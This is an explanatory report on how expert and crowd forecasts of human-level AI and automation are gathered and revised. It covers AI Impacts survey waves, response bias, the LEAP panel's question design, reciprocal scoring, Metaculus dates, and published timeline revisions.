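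The HLMI date depends heavily on the form of the question. In 2023, the average curve reached 50% after 17 years (2040) among people given fixed probabilities and after 34 years (2057) among people given fixed years. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two groups equal weight. Fixed years also produced later dates in earlier waves, and Grace and colleagues don't know which form gives the more accurate forecast. The 17-year difference is larger than the shift in the HLMI date between any two successive waves. However, because both forms count equally in the combined date, the effect makes the date itself uncertain more than it distorts the change from one wave to the next.

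### The four waves

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the size of every survey wave. AI Impacts ran the latest wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

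| Wave | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 352 | 2061 | over 60 years after HLMI | over 60 years |
| 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
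| December 2024 | 2023 authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts describes the 2024 wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 wave had over a thousand more respondents. AI Impacts also first reported the 2022 wave's forecast date as 2059, then as 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning. A one-year difference between waves, such as the one between 2016 and 2022, is therefore not evidence that expectations changed.

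The expected date for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the wait shortened only because time passed. The date then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. At that point the expected wait was 18 years, down from 45 in 2016.

The thirteen-year shift in the 50% date is less dramatic when expressed in probabilities, because a small rise in probability moves the date a long way where the curve is nearly flat. In 2022 the average curve gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, and the real curve was probably somewhat higher, since such curves rise fastest early on. The average researcher's estimate of the chance of HLMI by 2047 thus rose from a third or a little more to a half. The 10% date moved by only two years,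 from 2029 to 2027.

Forecasts for nearer milestones also moved less. The survey asks about specific tasks, which count as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do them within a year of deciding to. The 2023 survey included 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving long-standing problems in mathematics, and respondents put the mathematics problems 27 years away. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, 21 had earlier forecasts in 2023 and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year. If each forecast had been equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, there would have been about a 6% chance of at least 21 moving earlier. The task forecasts alone would be modest evidence that researchers had changed their views.

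The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they don't cover researchers' reactions to the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

### Every task or every occupation

The survey's second question about human-level AI is on what AI Impacts calls full automation of labour, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. As with HLMI, respondents are told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

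HLMI and full automation should arrive at almost the same time. Occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation they could not do. In 2023, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, so they should have given full automation about the same chance by then, or a higher one. Instead, they put its 50% date at 2116. Their 10% dates were ten years apart, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

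The gap appears in every wave. Grace and colleagues report that it exceeded 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and in December 2024 it was still 56 years. For the 2016 wave, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives median answers on full automation of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. These are medians rather than points on an averaged curve, so they aren't directly comparable with the dates in the table.

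In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and a different 774 answered the one on full automation. Respondents were assigned at random, so it is very unlikely that the more cautious researchers all ended up in one group. The gap probably comes from the questions or how people read them. Psychologists call a change in answers a framing effect when the wording differs but the content is the same. Grace and colleagues say the gap would be a framing effect if the two milestones are really the same event, and they offer several explanations without settling on any.

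Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. A researcher who thinks a war or a ban might halt AI research would therefore have reason to give a later date for full automation. But this could explain a 69-year gap only if many researchers thought such a disruption very likely.

The questions also come in a different order. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. In 2023 they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). A researcher who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than one who reads "every task" and pictures typical tasks.

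*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of being able to automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. Respondents therefore expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. This could help explain the gap of several decades between forecasts about occupations and forecasts about tasks, if people asked about occupations have the hardest tasks in mind and people asked about tasks don't.

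Some respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may consider adoption despite the instruction. AI Impacts noticed both possibilities when it tested the questions. If so, the two dates would not contradict each other, because the later one would be for a harder milestone.

A politician who wants to know how long there is to prepare can take either 2042 or 2098, the date for full automation, from the same survey wave, and the results don't show which is better. The direction of change is more dependable, since both dates moved earlier from 2022 to 2023 and again by the end of 2024. The full automation date moved more, by 48 years and then 18, so the gap between the two has been shrinking.

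### Who replies and who doesn't

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't answer its survey. If the average respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, and every non-respondent would have said 0%, the average for everyone contacted is 7.5%. If every non-respondent would have said 100%, the average is 92.5%. Both extremes are implausible, but the 15% response rate alone can't rule them out. The result is informative only if respondents and non-respondents have roughly the same expectations.

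Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. It criticizes the survey's other well-known result, a median probability of 5% that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Such a bias could arise if researchers who worry about AI are keener to take part, or if those who find the subject silly leave when they see the questions.

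Grace replies to criticisms of this sort in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with figures from 2023. She first argues that a 15% response rate is not unusually low. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was around 10%, and a 2025 survey of AI researchers got 4%. ESPAI's response rate is therefore as good as those of comparable surveys, though any of them could still be biased.

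Her evidence about people leaving midway is stronger. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the final page, and on average 96% of the people who saw a regular question answered it. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. So the extinction questions could have driven few people away.

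Worried people could still be more likely to take the survey in the first place, and Grace thinks AI safety researchers probably are. As a rough upper limit on their number, she uses the 10.3% of respondents who had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. She found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar, so removing the people with a special interest doesn't lower the figure.

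This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the 5%, but a less complete defence of the survey in general. Even respondents who had thought little about the subject chose to fill in a questionnaire on the future of AI. Grace also knows of a few researchers who declined because of their opinions. A very small informal poll suggested that such people might be about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high. The median answer to the extinction question rose to 10% in the 2024 wave, according to Portfolio, and the checks in the *FAQ* don't cover that wave.

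The most useful check on the HLMI date compares respondents with non-respondents on publicly available details. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and Grace and colleagues found that they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If half of the invited researchers had studied in Asia, they would make up about 42% of respondents, and weighting them back up to half would bring the date forward by roughly 8% of 11 years, or less than one year. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average invitee, but only around one invitee in ten was a woman, so this can't have changed the results much either.

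Comparing respondents with non-respondents by nationality and gender misses differences of opinion that don't follow those traits. A researcher who considers "high-level machine intelligence" a meaningless idea may delete the survey email, and so may one who is too busy working on it. The first would probably have given a late date and the second an early one.

Portfolio reports that the team behind the 2024 wave thinks the mailing list probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. AI Impacts can't correct this by sending more reminders, since they only reach people already on the list. If researchers inside the companies expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the survey's dates are later than those of the field as a whole.

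### What a shift between waves can mean

The shift in the date from 2060 to 2047 could come from researchers changing their minds, but it could also come from chance, a difference in the questions, or a different mix of people. Most respondents in one wave weren't in the previous one.

Chance can't explain much of the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Each person's probability for a given year lies between 0% and 100%, so the standard deviation can't exceed 50 points, and the average of 1,714 answers has a standard error of at most 50/√1714, or about 1.2 points. Between 10% and 50%, the 2023 curve rose by about two points a year, so an error of 1.2 points would move the date by roughly half a year, or perhaps a full year where the curve is flatter. The 2022 date was less certain because fewer people answered, but by far less than 13 years. Grace and colleagues also tested the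 change in the full-automation date among respondents who had received fixed probabilities and found p = 0.0052, which means that a difference at least that large would occur about once in 200 times if nothing had changed.

Changes in wording explain even less of the shift. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The two question forms can't account for the shift either. Even respondents who were given fixed years in 2023, the form that produces later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 figure. Respondents may still have read the same words differently. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two waves, and "unaided machines" may have brought different machines to mind in October 2023 than in the summer of 2022.

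In 2023, AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six, which changed the mix of respondents. Such a change can affect forecasts. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the conference people attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast, and those at a conference on human-level AI expected faster progress than the others. But Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

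A larger share of Asian-educated researchers could not account for the shift either. Their predicted dates were 11 years earlier than those of other respondents, so the date would have moved by only about 11 years even if nobody in the 2022 sample had studied in Asia and everybody in the 2023 sample had. The real change in the mix was surely far smaller.

Other answers hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. If AI Impacts had reached a more excitable group of researchers in 2023, these figures might have risen too. Their stability is only weak evidence that it didn't, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can stay at 20% while many individual answers change.

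Taken together, these checks make it likely that expectations in the profession really did move between 2022 and 2023. The five-year shift that followed is harder to judge. AI Impacts used the same six venues and had enough respondents to keep sampling error small. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and if the people who stopped replying were disproportionately those with late dates, the average would have moved earlier without anybody changing their mind. (The true fall was probably a little smaller. The 15% leaves out addresses that didn't work, and as a share of all addresses the 2023 rate was 14%.)

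Expectations across the field can also shift without individuals revising their forecasts, because newcomers can arrive with different ones. In 2023 the median respondent had worked for only five years in the area of AI they had been in longest. Many respondents therefore can't have been eligible for the 2016 survey. Newcomers can account for part of a change over seven years, but they matter much less over 14 months.

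In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey to find out whether individuals had changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. This apparent 14-year shift was in the opposite direction from the later ESPAI waves, but the group included only a few dozen people and the change wasn't statistically significant.

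Zhang and colleagues also surveyed researchers who hadn't taken part in 2016. This group gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, which was not significantly different from the 2016 result. But the researchers in the 2019 survey expected AI to reach many specific milestones sooner than researchers had expected in 2016, a change that the headline date alone doesn't show.

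## Panels, forecasting platforms and published revisions

AI Impacts surveys mostly different researchers in each wave. Other projects survey the same people repeatedly, keep one question open for years, or publish each revision a named forecaster makes. These methods make it easier to see when people change their minds. But panels lose members, and a question that made sense in 2020 may no longer measure what it was meant to in 2026.

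### Inside the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts whom policymakers might consult to join its panel, LEAP. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe drawing up lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of well-funded AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. The expanded lists contained 4,013 people, 280 of whom (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. The institute found other panelists through recommendations from invited experts and through a TIME magazine list.

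The people who joined the panel differed from those on the original lists. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of the lists but 28% of respondents. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the lists but only 8% of respondents. The institute therefore gives some answers more weight so that the panel resembles the lists in age, education, affiliation and several other traits. Weighting brought the effective altruism share to 12% and the laboratory share to 16%, and the main results hardly changed. As with AI Impacts' checks on non-response, weighting can't correct for differences of opinion that are unrelated to the recorded traits.

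Panelists answer five or six forecasting questions about once a month, on topics that change from month to month. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy. In the first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. The number of experts finishing a survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second, then by only 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth round, on catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, on possible benefits such as longer lives.

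Panelists also explain their forecasts in written rationales, which totaled 1.7 million words in the first three rounds. The institute pays prizes for the best ones. A rationale can show that a low forecast has little to do with AI, as Dan Mayland's did for the Millennium Prize Problems.

On many questions, each panelist gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each person's three answers, combine the distributions, and split the variance of the result into two parts:

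total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

The variance of an equally weighted pool of forecasts combines the uncertainty within each forecast and the disagreement between forecasters. Suppose Ana expects AI to assist with 15% of work hours, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and Ben expects 25%, with a standard deviation of 8. Their variances are 36 and 64, which average 50. Their means are each 5 points from the overall mean of 20, which adds a variance of 25. Uncertainty therefore accounts for two-thirds of the total variance of 75, and disagreement for one-third.

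Across all the LEAP questions of this type, 49% of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. For the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, uncertainty's share of the variation fell from 65% in forecasts for 2025 to 53% in forecasts for 2030. Both uncertainty and disagreement were greater for the later date, but disagreement grew faster. These percentages are rough because variance depends heavily on extreme outcomes, and panelists gave no answers beyond their 25th and 75th percentiles, so the institute had to assume the rest of each distribution.

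The same question shows how background information can complicate a forecast. The median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of work hours in 2030. Panelists had seen a figure of 2% for current use, but a later version of the study behind that figure implied about 4.1%. The forecast was nine times the figure panelists saw, but only about 4.4 times the revised one.

### What the panel revised, and when it expects AGI

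In spring 2026, the institute repeated a question from LEAP's first round for the first time. The question was where AI would stand in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Panelists had answered by spreading their probability over the scale's levels. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

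Among people who answered both times, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the average superforecaster forecast from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. About a quarter made large revisions, then, many of which cancelled out in the average. A survey of different people each time would have shown only the small net rise. But even panel data don't show whether someone made a large revision because of new evidence or because they answered a vague question differently the second time.

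In the same round, panelists forecast the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. Panelists then forecast the year this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

If we treat the experts' medians as one person's beliefs, they imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 rather than 50%, because the 2050 date is conditional and the condition has only an 80% chance of being met. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is midway between 50% and 75%, and interpolating between the experts' dates for those two levels gives around 2057.

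This is the better date to compare with AI Impacts' surveys, whose averages include people who think a milestone may never arrive. It falls between the December 2024 dates for HLMI (2042) and full automation of labour (2098). It may be later than the HLMI date, even though AGI as LEAP defines it doesn't require physical work, because a majority of panelists must recognise AGI and because the definition leads people to think about occupations, which seems to push dates later in AI Impacts' surveys.

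The superforecasters also expected faster progress on METR's time horizon. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In the 2025 rounds, superforecasters had expected slightly less progress overall than experts.

### The three-scenario question

For LEAP's most disputed question, which was in its first round, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert predicted 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

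Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argues in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the survey's slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress for the lowest option, and that panelists had no way to choose less. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers in some modern homes. Bouchard later pointed out that Metaculus users did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. She worried that the scenarios would anchor panelists' answers, so that someone who expects AI to stall might reconsider on learning that the "slow" future includes robots doing chores.

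Connacher Murphy, who worked on the survey, replied that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario. He added that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario, and that more options would make the survey longer and the answers less careful. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, noted that the slow scenario received only 28%, which suggested to him that panelists did not find it a high bar. Bouchard answered that any result could be explained away in this manner. He argued that if the slow scenario had received 95%, a defender could have said that panelists saw through the framing.

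Bouchard is right that researchers can't measure a framing effect by asking only one version of a question. They would have to give part of the panel a scenario in which AI stalls and compare the answers. Murphy said the institute was testing framing within LEAP. It has reason to, because wording strongly affected the answers in one of its 2023 surveys. According to Bouchard, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Murphy sees this more as a problem with measuring very small probabilities than with framing in general.

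The institute made a separate error when it originally described the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. Bouchard compared the question to an election in which a model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote. The candidate's chance of winning may be 70% or 90%, but it is certainly not 55%.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works out how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. The institute scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average share:

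0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

If the institute scored by absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Both answers differ from the 23% probability she gives to rapid progress.

Working backwards, if a panelist with the same view of her colleagues answers 23%, she gives rapid progress a chance of only about 4%. If she expects 10% of the panel to be wrong whatever happens, her 23% corresponds to a chance of about 16%. If she misread the question and wrote down her own probability, that probability is 23%. David Mathers, a superforecaster, admitted during the online discussion that he had misread the question, and titotal doubts he was the only one, because the question was three and a half pages long.

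By early December 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement. Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking panelists to predict the panel's verdict. Even if a panelist would stubbornly call any future "rapid", Karger argued, researchers still learn something by asking him what his colleagues will say, and they can reward him for getting it right. titotal replied that one number can't separate a panelist's view of AI from her view of the panel. Someone who predicts that half the panel will say "rapid" may be unsure about AI, or may think that the panelists will answer at random. titotal would first ask for each person's own probabilities, then add a separate question that the institute can score.

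Karger also argued that the error doesn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that it concerns one of the 18 questions. The most closely related finding is that experts expect slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies do. Correcting the error probably strengthens that finding, since the calculations above put the chance of rapid progress below 23%. But the published answers aren't enough to estimate that chance reliably.

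### Rewarding forecasts before anyone knows the truth

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, the XPT, combined forecasting with debate. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part between June and October 2022, and the institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Participants first made forecasts alone, which later let the organisers see what the debate changed. They then debated and revised their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise once more. The debate changed little in their forecasts of the risks from AI, and the two groups remained far apart.

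Many of the questions ran to 2100, so prizes for accuracy would have come too late to motivate forecasters. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Suppose Ana and Ben must each predict a second group's median estimate of the probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100. Each starts with $100 and loses $1 for every squared percentage point of error. If the group's median is 4% and Ana predicted 5%, she loses $1 and receives $99. Ben predicted 12%, an error of 8 points, so he loses $64 and receives $36.

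This can encourage honest work. Ana doesn't know what the second group will say, but she believes its members are careful and have the same evidence, so her best way to predict their answer is to study the evidence herself, much as she would if someone could pay her for being right about the catastrophe.

The scheme fails when somebody knows something the others don't. Suppose Ben has found a mistake in an argument that everybody else relies on, and 12% is the best estimate. He would have earned the full $100 by ignoring his discovery and predicting 4%. If the whole second group shares a mistaken belief, everyone who predicts that belief is paid as though it were true. A forecaster can also do well by knowing the other participants' opinions instead of the subject. The XPT's organisers reduced these problems by also asking people for their own beliefs, so Ben could record 12% as his own belief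 and 4% as his prediction of the others' answer. But only the prediction about other people could earn him money this century.

LEAP's three-scenario question ties rewards more closely to events than reciprocal scoring does. The panelists who vote in 2030 will have seen what AI can do by then, while the other forecasters in reciprocal scoring know no more about the future than Ben does.

Delphi is an older way to have experts revise their judgments, and it needs no prizes. Experts answer anonymously, a coordinator sends them a summary of the answers and reasons, and they answer again. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, although they may still conform to the majority. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues used Delphi in *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* to decide what the field should study, not to predict dates. Their experts gave high priority to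 checking forecasts that have only partly resolved and to the quality of measures of AI progress.

### Forecasts that depend on a test result

People who disagree about the future of AI may disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what effects those abilities would have. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, used conditional questions to separate the two. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. At that speed, each year would bring as much improvement as the roughly three years from before ChatGPT to the release of GPT-5.

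METR wanted to learn how to interpret the results of its tests and where experts disagree most. A small example shows how conditional answers can help. Suppose Ana gives AI a 20% chance of matching top researchers by 2027. She thinks a threefold speed-up has a 50% chance if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability of a speed-up is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%

Ben also gives a speed-up a 14% chance, but he would say 14% whether or not AI matched the researchers. An ordinary survey would record Ana and Ben as agreeing, but the conditional question shows that a test result could raise Ana's forecast from 14% to 50% and leave Ben's unchanged. METR could then ask Ben what he thinks would hold progress back, such as a shortage of computing power, and look for a test that would change his mind too.

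The pilot had only eight specialists and ten superforecasters, so one or two unusual participants could noticeably change a group's result. It therefore tested the method more than it measured expert opinion. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because if AI doesn't match top researchers by 2027, nobody will learn whether a speed-up would have followed.

### How Metaculus's date moved later

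Metaculus has kept a question open since 2020 on when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly announced. In August 2025, the median forecast was April 2027. By July 2026, it had moved 16 months later, to August 2028, although AI systems had set many benchmark records during that time.

Most of those records had no bearing on the question. For it to resolve, a single system must do all of the following:

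- pass a demanding text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

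The date therefore depends on whichever condition takes longest. Once a system can solve the puzzles and the exam problems, further improvement in mathematics doesn't bring the announcement closer. The rule about training data may become harder to meet as AI improves, because developers train language models on huge collections of text that probably include many SAT exams. AI companies also have little commercial reason to teach their best model a 1984 Atari game or to organise a formal Turing test. A system might be able to do everything on the list for years before anyone demonstrates it.

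The median date also moves later when time passes without an announcement. If forecasters think the chance of an announcement is the same every month, then after 11 months without one they expect the same wait as before, and the median date moves 11 months later without anyone changing their view of AI. On Metaculus, the median wait was 20 months in August 2025 and 25 months in July 2026, so the median date moved 16 months later. The passage of time alone can explain 11 of those months, and only the other five need another explanation.

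Under the same assumption, a median wait of 20 months corresponds to a chance of about 3.4% per month, and one of 25 months to about 2.7%. Forecasters may have come to think that nobody would bother to run the tests. The forecasters themselves may also have changed, since Metaculus lets users come and go and its running forecast does not come from a fixed panel. The slipping date is a small forecasting error that accumulates, like the StarCraft date that always seemed to be seven months away. It is not evidence that AI progress slowed down.

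### Forecasters who publish their revisions

The AI Futures Project moved its dates in the opposite direction during the same period. Its members forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because the project publishes the estimates of named people, a new date means that someone has changed their mind.

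| Forecaster | Median at the start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10% and 90% dates, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027, April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027, October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027, January 2050 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April revisions mainly to METR's time horizon measurements. METR had released a new version with a faster trend, and new models had stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one, citing how impressive he found Anthropic's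 Claude Opus 4.6.

By a simplified calculation, the shorter doubling time mattered more to Kokotajlo's forecast than the lower requirement. The record at 80% success was about 1.5 hours in April 2026, and a year of work is roughly 2,000 hours. Going from 1.5 hours to three years of work takes about 12 doublings, or 66 months at 5.5 months each. A doubling time of 4 months shortens the wait by 18 months, to 48. Lowering the requirement to one year of work removes only about another six months. With both changes, the calculation ends in late 2029. Kokotajlo's April median is more than a year earlier because he expects the doublings to speed up. That expectation is harder to check against existing data than the doubling time.

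The April update also mentions that revenue from coding tools was growing fast and that researchers at AI companies were still predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they give such predictions some weight, but not too much, because many other researchers expect this automation to take longer.

By August, the forecasters wanted to rely less on the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added a method based on company revenue and another, which they prefer, based on coding uplift. Uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it, so 1 means no help at all. In the simple version of their method, the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

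months until an automated coder = d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimates that u is 2, U is 20 and d is 5, which gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. By that estimate, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028, half a year after his overall median.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, and the evidence on it conflicts. A METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 estimated their uplift at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other two estimates unchanged, the automated coder arrives in about May 2029 if uplift is 1.2, and in about September 2027 if it is 4. The employees may well overestimate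 how much AI helps them, but Lifland and colleagues argue that their survey answers can still show the trend if the overestimate hasn't been growing.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent studies would provide, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. Kokotajlo also set his doubling time for uplift partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

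The forecasters also compared events with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025. They estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed in April and 70–90% in August. Lifland and colleagues describe the overall change since April as slight, although Kokotajlo's median moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five. Their dates assume that AI companies will move as fast as is technically feasible. If a company pauses its work or a government slows it down, an automated coder could arrive late, which would not necessarily show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

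## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Forecasts made since 2021 have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Older forecasts don't show this pattern, and some recent ones clearly overestimated progress.

### Milestones from the 2016 and 2022 surveys

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when each of 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, would become feasible for AI. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, graded the median answers six and a half years later. The survey counted a task as feasible if it could be achieved within a year, so he assumed that anything AI had done by early 2023 was feasible by early 2022, and checked the forecasts for that date, 5.5 years after the survey.

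By his count, AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and the experts' probabilities added up to roughly nine. Their Brier score was 0.19, and it would have been worse if they had all expected faster or slower progress. Shortening every predicted wait by a factor of 1.2 raises the score to 0.21, and a factor of 1.5 raises it to 0.26. Lengthening the waits by the same factors raises it to 0.25 and 0.27.

The experts were better at predicting how many tasks AI would master than which ones. Giving every task the same 28% chance, which also gives an expected total of nine, would have scored about 0.22, only slightly worse than the experts. They knew something about the order, because their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their dates among the tasks, though he tried only one shuffle. He also judged them a little harshly by rounding their probabilities down. If they gave a task a 10% chance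 within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted it as 10% after 5.5 years, although a straight line between the two points gives 24%.

AI progressed faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. They expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They also expected it to beat the best human players of StarCraft and Angry Birds in 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander judged in 2023 that it had done none of these three things. He found that the experts' median date was too early for six milestones and too late for six others.

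Such counts depend on the grader. Levermore put a 90% interval of 7 to 15 around his count of ten, and he changed his mind about two milestones within days, according to a note in the version posted by his research organisation, Rethink Priorities. Alexander graded two milestones inconsistently, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video. He lists both as early successes in his table for the 2016 forecasts but as unachieved in his table for the 2022 ones. Without them, the experts would count as too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about four.

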